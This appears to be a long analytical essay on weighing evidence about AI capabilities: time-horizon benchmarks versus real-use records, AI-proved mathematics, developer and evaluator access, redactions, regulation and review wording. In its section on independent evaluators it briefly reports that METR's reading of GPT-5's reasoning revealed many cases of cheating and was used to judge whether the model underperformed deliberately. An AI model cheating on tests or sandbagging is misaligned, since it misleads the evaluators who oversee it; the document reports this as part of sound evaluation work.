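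Naam, a writer who wants forecasters to rely on records of real use, thinks these figures show a serious fault in the best-known charts of AI progress. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed at 80% of 16-minute tasks. He puts the corresponding benchmark horizons at 33 times OpenAI's figure, or nearly nine hours, and 41 times Google's, or just over six hours. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success lengthened much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

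Those benchmark horizons are Naam's extrapolations from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements. He used a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The scores of leading models are uncertain by about three points either way, enough to lengthen a horizon by half or shorten it by a third. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and the comparison understates the gap because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

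The choice of an 80% threshold matters even more. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. If each rate applies to a task in the middle of its band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale), METR's formula gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

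At an 80% success rate, progress looks very slow, which supports Naam. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the roughly four months on METR's earlier graph. The gap between the benchmark horizon and OpenAI's figure is also smaller at 50%. METR has called its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, but a benchmark horizon of 16 hours would be about seven times OpenAI's figure.

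The curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon because it lies far outside the bands that OpenAI reported. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would barely change, but the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 28. A small error by the classifier could therefore remove much of the gap or widen it.

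Ambiguous requests also greatly lower the 80% figure. METR tries to remove tasks with confusing instructions, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something vague or impossible, or give it a broken tool. For example, if one request in ten is impossible, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of up to about 11 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. Google's figure of nine minutes has no such adjustment, which may partly explain why it is lower.

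Familiarity with the work may also explain part of the gap. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. But the adjustment is right only if the companies' classifiers estimate how long such an expert would take. OpenAI says only that the estimate is for "a human", and if its classifier estimates a newcomer's time, no adjustment is needed.

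Human help also complicates the comparison. METR's agents work alone, and OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed on their own. If a researcher steps in after five minutes, the task doesn't count as completed alone, even if the agent would eventually have finished it. Many of the tasks that agents did not complete alone probably succeeded with help. If more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, as they had earlier in the year, then the 35% that agents completed alone would imply a total success rate above 70%. This inference is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports.

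The tasks also differ. METR's must be scored automatically, while OpenAI's are whatever researchers choose to delegate. Such a difference can easily produce a thirtyfold gap. METR (2026) found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. METR also cites an OpenAI test based on paid software jobs. In that test, a job's price, which roughly indicates the hours it takes, did not predict whether models could do it.

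Naam's figures are therefore a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that someone can give an agent without checking on it. They are much weaker evidence that benchmarks overstate ability by a factor of 33, since familiarity, ambiguity and the choice of threshold could each explain much of that number. A few months of records from one company are not enough to establish his claim about slow progress, especially as researchers were changing what they delegated. Benjamin Todd also points out that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks in METR's original study as on the others.

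Better definitions would probably not close the whole gap, though. OpenAI's agents failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code for running its models, even though the company had strong reasons to make the agents work.

### What a solved problem proves

The mathematical results of 2026 are another kind of evidence of what AI systems can do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder's analysis on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, it counted 32 that researchers or AI systems had resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November.

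Most of the usual objections to a high test score don't apply here. A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had found, although it may have learned useful methods and partial results from its training data. The result also doesn't depend on a lenient judge, because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) records that the Lean community certified it the next day. Such a proof shows that a system can, in at least one set-up, do mathematics that generations of experts had failed to do.

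The count of 32 is less open to cherry-picking than a single result publicised by a company, which can choose its best from everything it tried. The problems on djbinder's list depend on what mathematicians had written about, not on what suited AI. The analysis also tests whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need less insight than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

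But the 32% is the share of problems that someone resolved, not a success rate. It doesn't measure how many attempts each solution took, which the proof itself doesn't show, or how often AI systems tried and failed on the rest.

Google DeepMind reported failures as well as successes for an earlier system, Aletheia. In December 2025 it ran the system on 700 open problems from an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, the researchers obtained 200 answers that they could clearly evaluate, and only 13 of those (6.5%) were useful, which is less than 2% of the problems attempted. The same system also produced all the mathematics in a research paper, using methods from a field that its human authors didn't know well. Models have improved greatly since then, so the failure rate is out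 of date, but it shows how little one can learn about reliability from a list of successes. Experts also had to sift Aletheia's answers, whereas a computer can easily reject a faulty Lean proof.

Announcements also often omit cost, and even a published price can be incomplete. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, give the company credit for publishing the price. But the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not report how many attempts it took to write it or how many trial runs came before the final one. The price therefore covers only the successful run, not the work that led to it. Google also did not check whether the agents had copied existing code, although students often build simple operating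 systems and many are available online. The result is much weaker evidence than a new proof, since the answer may have been in the training data.

The amount of human guidance is the hardest thing to establish. Alpöge said he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof shows what an expert and Claude could do together, but not whether Claude would have succeeded with a less able partner or alone.

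Interviews don't always establish how much credit belongs to people and how much to AI. OpenAI interviewed researchers about the main ideas behind its recent models. They credited people with all of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that some researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

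Everyone can also agree when a proof is finished, which is not true of most research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment on work without such a clear endpoint, in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When their own AI reviewers found faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course.

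Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. But the agents' logs support the verdict. The researchers spent more than a hundred hours using them to trace where each project went wrong. An agent that can prove a famous conjecture might still choose its next experiment poorly, and the mathematical results alone would not show this.

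## Who runs the tests and who can see the results

Most records of real use and many benchmark scores come from the companies that make the models. Even when a test is sound, whoever runs it can influence which results readers see. Reviews draw on four main sources, which differ in their access to models, their freedom to publish and their likely biases.

| Source | Access to models | What it can publish | Likely bias |
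|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete, including unreleased models | Whatever they choose, within the law | They want customers, investors and permission to release |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever a developer grants | Depends on the contract; developers can often redact | They need developers' goodwill to get access again |
| Government institutes | Early access by agreement, sometimes without safeguards | General findings, but not classified ones | Political pressure and reliance on companies' cooperation |
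| Academics and public leaderboards | Mostly released models | Nearly everything | Striking results attract attention, and some leaderboards sell services to developers |

### Developers' own reports

A system card is a report in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. Developers can run checks that outsiders can't, such as testing a model without its safeguards or reading all of its working text. They also largely decide what to disclose and when. According to Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card because it didn't consider it a frontier model, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

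Some developers now disclose much more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with volunteering alarming details in its August 2026 report. His favourable view assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

Commercial pressure can bias a developer's results in either direction. High scores on useful work attract customers and investors. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on its hardest, vaguest coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that nobody had audited the company's figures, which came days after it filed to go public. On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score, because a high one can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release.

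### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead readers with accurate numbers by choosing which benchmarks, settings and rivals to include. Suppose two models are equally good overall and each leads on ten of twenty benchmarks. Either developer could publish only its ten wins and appear clearly ahead. It could also run its own model with a lot of computing power and compare the score with a rival's at default settings, or with that of a rival's older model.

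How a model compares with others also depends on which subjects are tested. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in programming has lasted through most generations, while its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. A chart of software benchmarks alone would therefore make Claude look better than a broader selection would.

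Public leaderboards are supposed to test every model in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, users type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could test many private versions of a model there and reveal only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

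Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points above its true level on average. New votes after release would gradually remove that error, but not an advantage from tuning a version to please voters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

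Singh and colleagues also found that the leaderboard gave some developers far more data on users' requests and votes than others. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In the researchers' own experiment, training on such data more than doubled one model's win rate on a test of similar requests. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their evidence on private testing doesn't depend on trusting Cohere's models.

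The leaderboard's operators denied that it was unfair, arguing that any developer could submit more versions. They had already promised to tighten their rules after the Llama 4 episode. They agreed to change how often users see each model, but they did not end private testing. The leaderboard has since become a company that sells evaluation services to developers, so it now has a financial interest in pleasing some of the companies it ranks.

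### Independent evaluators

Academics usually test released models and can publish what they like, but they can't see how a developer trained a model or what the developer is about to release. Independent evaluators such as METR negotiate for more access. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when METR tested GPT-5 it could read the model's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to establish whether the results could be misleading. OpenAI redacted some details, but METR's Lucas Sato wrote that this did not affect the conclusions.

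Evaluators' right to publish has become harder to agree on as they have gained access to more sensitive information. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation republished by The Indian Express, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications in early October 2026, although both had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it normally redacts only confidential information.

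Anthropic then set out three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space, but they cannot see customer data or model architecture.

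METR does not accept payment from the companies it tests. It relies on donations, although developers give it free access and tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

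Dependence on companies for access is probably a bigger problem than money, and METR has been unusually frank about it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. None of them could veto the final report, but each could withdraw without anyone being told. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider important to its main findings. Readers can therefore learn little from the report about which company is ahead, although METR had relevant information.

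### Government institutes

Governments can offer the expertise and secure facilities of their security agencies, which private evaluators can't. In November 2024, the US and UK institutes published their first joint pre-release test of a model. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the easiest cybersecurity tasks and 36% of those at the next level, apprentice.

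By May 2026, the US centre had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* explains that developers often give the centre versions of their models with few or no safeguards, and that it can test them in classified settings. Reducing safeguards improves the measurement because refusals no longer hide what a model can do. But public reviews can't use classified results, so they may miss some of the best evidence on dangerous capabilities.

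The US centre's independence is also in doubt. The agreements are voluntary, and as of May no law gave the centre permanent standing. The government removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has shown that this changed a test result, but an administration that promotes American AI companies has an interest in what the centre finds and when it publishes.

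### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows that an outsider with deep access can learn a lot, little of which the public may see. METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether anything would soon limit it.

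Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, published long extracts from the report. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, figures for code output and spending on agents, and internal staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld a few items. Two of its researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data and commenting on METR's work, so the study was less independent of the company than a fully external audit would be.

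The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it allows for faults in the index as well as statistical noise.

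"Twice as fast" depends on the earlier pace as much as the recent one. METR warned that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace was 25% higher, the speed-up would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9. Like Epoch AI's original, the index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, which would make its estimate too low.

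METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If these effects simply add together, then without that use of AI, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more data.

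Staff surveys gave a much higher figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company could be progressing only twice as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project about 1.8 times as fast.

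### Findings that readers cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

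Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This is a serious reason to withhold details of training methods, but a less persuasive one for withholding evidence that wouldn't help a competitor. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor.

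METR's record is a reason to give its judgement some weight. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. It criticised the size, questions and framing of a staff survey, which had 16 respondents according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to have written that. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its findings do not seem to have only confirmed what the staff expected.

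Neither point removes the need for another group to review the evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of them. Another group with the same access might reach a different conclusion, particularly about causes and obstacles. The public report explains where the estimate of 1.9 comes from, which makes it easier to assess, but outsiders can't recalculate it because most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are private.

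The study is good evidence that Anthropic's benchmark progress has sped up, but weaker evidence of why or for how long. Without deep access, though, the public would know even less. A second evaluator could check METR's analysis without publishing any trade secrets. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful option, a congressional subpoena for the full report.

### Models the public cannot see

Anthropic had trained at least three models that were still unreleased when METR published its study. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. METR estimated a 1.9-times speed-up in the trend, higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because it included newer internal models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos,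 and otherwise kept its old pace.

A review that relies on public evidence therefore describes a frontier that developers may already have passed. Epoch AI estimates that leading reasoning models improve by 14 index points a year. At that rate, a model that a company keeps to itself for four months would be nearly 5 points ahead of what the public evidence shows. The delay varies between companies and models, so a reviewer can't correct for it by adding 5 points to every public score.

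The gap between what developers and outsiders can see matters most for claims about what AI systems cannot do. "No public model can complete this task" may be true even if an unreleased model routinely completes it inside a company. Developers can also run their own models with far more computing power than most customers can, so even a released model may do more inside the company than outside it.

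### Testing and disclosure duties in late 2026

The European Union imposes broader legal duties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and test their models, including with adversarial attacks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

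Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's rules. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of the most powerful models and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. The code calls for giving these evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice, and the full reports aren't automatically public. The EU's rules therefore give regulators much more new evidence than they give writers of public reviews.

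The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to test frontier models before release or to publish the results. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures or a starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so evaluators without access to it could not check whether a company had met its standards.

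Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord does not give clear instructions for independent reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

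Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part. In addition, they must regularly send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover some of what public reviews miss, but they are confidential. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

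### Standards for reporting a test

A law that requires developers to publish test results doesn't ensure that the results are informative. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, initially covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it should explain what ability a test measures and why it matters, describe the questions and scoring, and report how they drew out the model's best performance. They should also report the uncertainty in the score, any human baseline, and how they reasoned from the result to a conclusion about risk. With those details, a reader can tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability or weak testing.

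In October 2026, METR proposed standards for the relationship between developers and evaluators, calling for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In its own reports, METR states whether redactions affected the conclusions. However, it mentioned redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* only when it considered them highly relevant, so the companies may have removed material without the report mentioning it.

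These standards would do less to prevent selective reporting, because a developer can describe every published test perfectly and withhold the results of tests that went badly. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before starting them. AI developers could similarly give an outside body a list of planned tests and settings before each release, then account for every item on it afterwards. The body could keep sensitive entries secret and still publish the number of missing results.

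## How reviews weigh evidence and word their findings

Even if companies disclosed everything, reviewers would still face hundreds of studies of uneven quality, many with conflicting results. They have to choose which studies to trust and then summarise the results in a sentence that a minister can read. Both steps involve judgement, and summarising can lose a lot of information.

### Who writes and who decides

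Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second *International AI Safety Report*. Over 100 experts contributed, but the writing team had just over 30 members. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, so developers commented on a draft about their own products. The writers used the comments they considered appropriate. Nobody outside the team had a veto, and Bengio, as chair, had final responsibility for the text.

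The nominees form an advisory panel that gives only technical feedback. Only some of them are officials. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists an employee of the US Department of Commerce for the United States and a scientist from Sony for Japan. For the second edition, Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency (Australian Government, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Thirty countries nominated someone for the first edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 for the second, all of the original countries except the United States.

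The 40 members of the United Nations panel wrote its Preliminary Report within three months of their first meeting, with drafting help from three staff of the United Nations University. They worked through one three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel planned to consult outside experts more widely after the report was published, whereas the Safety Report's writers consulted them before publication.

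The panel's report shows signs of haste in places. In its chapter on the economy, the panel reports that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, the figure becomes "over 60%", 1940 becomes 1945, and the reference to the United States is missing.

A group that needs broad consensus will tend to settle on wording that most members can accept. Writers with full discretion can make sharper claims, but a reader can't tell whether the advisers agreed with them. In the first Safety Report, contributors acknowledged that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". Neither review has a procedure for signed dissents, so readers rarely learn who disagreed about what. A government's nominee on the list also doesn't mean that the government accepts the findings, whereas at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), government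 delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

### Which sources count

The first Safety Report accepted research that had not passed peer review, because the field moves faster than journals. It listed signs of quality for its writers to look for, such as a clear account of methods and limitations, fair treatment of objections, and influence among other scientists. Influence is a weak test, since a famous company's announcement can be influential whatever its quality.

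In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated references", which they define as anything a for-profit AI company published and any paper with more than half its authors at such companies. Of the first 100 references, 45 have the asterisk. That share partly reflects the subject, because the opening chapter introduces the models, and a developer's system card is the obvious source for describing one.

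The marking also seems incomplete. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk. Neither does OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, although each company employed most of its paper's authors. Both papers appeared at academic conferences, so the review's writers may have exempted peer-reviewed work, but their definition doesn't mention an exemption. The asterisk also doesn't show where data came from, so a paper by academics gets no mark even if a company supplied the figures they analysed.

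The UN panel's Preliminary Report gives no rule on preprints or company sources. It sometimes qualifies a claim with a single word, such as "reportedly" in its statement that developers are using AI to generate 75% of their new code. But its account of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview discovered has no such qualifier, although its sources are Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which had used the model on its browser. Those claims may well be right, since other people can inspect a software flaw once it is published, but a reader would still want to know which claims an outsider had checked.

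### When studies disagree

Some apparent conflicts disappear when the reviewer describes the ability more precisely. Leading models answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Bengio and colleagues reconcile these results by calling capabilities "jagged", meaning that a model can excel at a hard task and fail at one that people find simpler. The term doesn't explain the pattern, and a buyer can't use it to predict which simple tasks a model will fail, but it does keep readers from judging a model by only its successes or only its failures.

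The evidence on productivity is harder to reconcile. Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report cites METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, alongside several studies that found gains. One of these, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour. The Safety Report sensibly does not pool such results into one estimate, because an average over programmers and support staff would not describe either group accurately. But readers who see only a list of mixed results can't tell whether the differences come from the tasks, the people or the tools.

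In another study they cite, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for different kinds of task. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked faster and produced better results. On a task designed to be beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The model and the profession were the same throughout, so the type of task must explain much of the contrast. This connects the two passages, because jagged abilities should produce mixed effects on productivity.

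The Safety Report only sets out possibilities for the future. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, and only a reversal would contradict that. The range is unsurprising because the team disagreed about the future and could agree on a list of possibilities more easily than on a forecast. It included Sayash Kapoor, who argues elsewhere that AI will change society slowly, like earlier technologies, and Tom Davidson, who has written about how AI research by AI could lead to an explosion in capability. The report also includes some outside forecasts, which at least attach numbers to dates.

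The United Nations panel, by contrast, sometimes resolves conflicting evidence too quickly. It cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the difference as evidence that institutions shape the effects of AI. That could be true, but the US figure covers only one young age group, and the panel does not say that the Danish data are limited in the same way. Testing the explanation would require the same measurement from both countries. Later, in its list of evidence gaps, the panel says that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about the effects on jobs.

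### "Can", "reliably" and "could not rule out"

Reviewers use a few short phrases to express most of what they know about capabilities, and the phrases need very different evidence.

A review can say that a model "can" do something after one genuine success. A model that has proved a theorem can prove theorems, even if many earlier attempts failed. "Can reliably" is a claim about how often the model succeeds, so it means little without a success rate. The rate needed also depends on the task. A tool that drafts slogans may count as reliable if four in five are usable, but a payment system that loses one transfer in five would not.

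"Cannot yet" can describe a limit of the models or a gap in the evidence, and the two are easy to confuse. A reviewer who writes that models cannot yet do something is claiming inability, which failed tests alone don't establish. The UN panel mostly uses the phrase for gaps in the scientific evidence, as when it lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". This wording leaves open what the models can do.

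"Could not rule out" also describes the limits of what the testers knew. It would be true of the 2025 tests for help with biological weapons whether the testers thought the chance of such help was 2% or 90%. A policymaker can learn from it that nobody has shown the model to be safe, which matters if the burden of proof is on the developer, but can easily read it as a polite way of saying that the danger is probable. Bengio avoided this in a note on OpenAI's o3 model, added just before the first edition came out. He wrote that there was no information to "confirm nor rule out" major new risks, which made it clear that evidence was missing in both directions.

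### One sentence traced to its source

In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that coding agents now "reliably complete some tasks" on which a human programmer would spend about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit was less than 10 minutes. One source they cite is the paper by Kwa and colleagues that introduced METR's time horizon. That paper explains the method, but it dates from March 2025, before the models in question existed, so the half-hour figure must come from a later measurement.

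Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues say the best models of 2025 succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes. This matches METR's original estimate for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before the report's cut-off date, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which also rounds to half an hour. The details below are for GPT-5.

| Detail | Short version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
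| Model | AI agents | GPT-5, working through METR's scaffold |
| Date | Now | Released in August 2025 |
| Tasks | Some coding tasks | About 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score |
| Success rate | Reliably | 80%, read off a fitted curve |
| Length | About half an hour | 25 minutes |
| Human comparison | A human programmer | Skilled people new to the task, counting only successful attempts |
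| Set-up | Not stated | Repeated runs without human help, within limits on tokens and time |

The most important detail lost is the success rate. If "reliably" means nine times in ten, the curve fitted earlier to the Safety Report's figures gives a task length of about 10 minutes, measured by how long people take. At a 50% success rate, the headline could have been two hours for the same model on the same tests.

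The choice of human comparison also matters, because an engineer who knows the project might be much faster than METR's contractors. The uncertainty is also missing, although METR's interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

Models often succeed every time on one task and fail every time on another of the same length, so an 80% success rate doesn't mean that each half-hour job has a one-in-five chance of going wrong. "Reliably complete some tasks" describes this pattern rather well, because "some" leaves room for tasks that models consistently fail, but few readers would guess that from the sentence.

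Adding the detail doesn't have to make the sentence longer. For example, "In METR's 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed about four in five self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 25 minutes" has 20 words, the same as the part of the original it replaces. It still omits the scoring method and the margin of error, which could go in a note.

Summarizing a finding can also change its meaning. The United Nations panel writes that on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, agents outperform human researchers on tasks taking up to two hours, though their success rates fall on tasks taking eight. In METR's 2024 paper on RE-Bench, however, people and agents worked on the same seven problems with different time budgets. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher with eight hours and much higher with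 32. The panel presents a finding about how people and agents use extra time as a finding about task length.

### Should reviews grade their confidence?

Neither review formally grades its confidence in its findings. The IPCC does, using two scales. One runs from very low to very high confidence, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The other gives probabilities, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by between 2.5 and 4°C in the long run, and it assigned high confidence to that finding based on the evidence.

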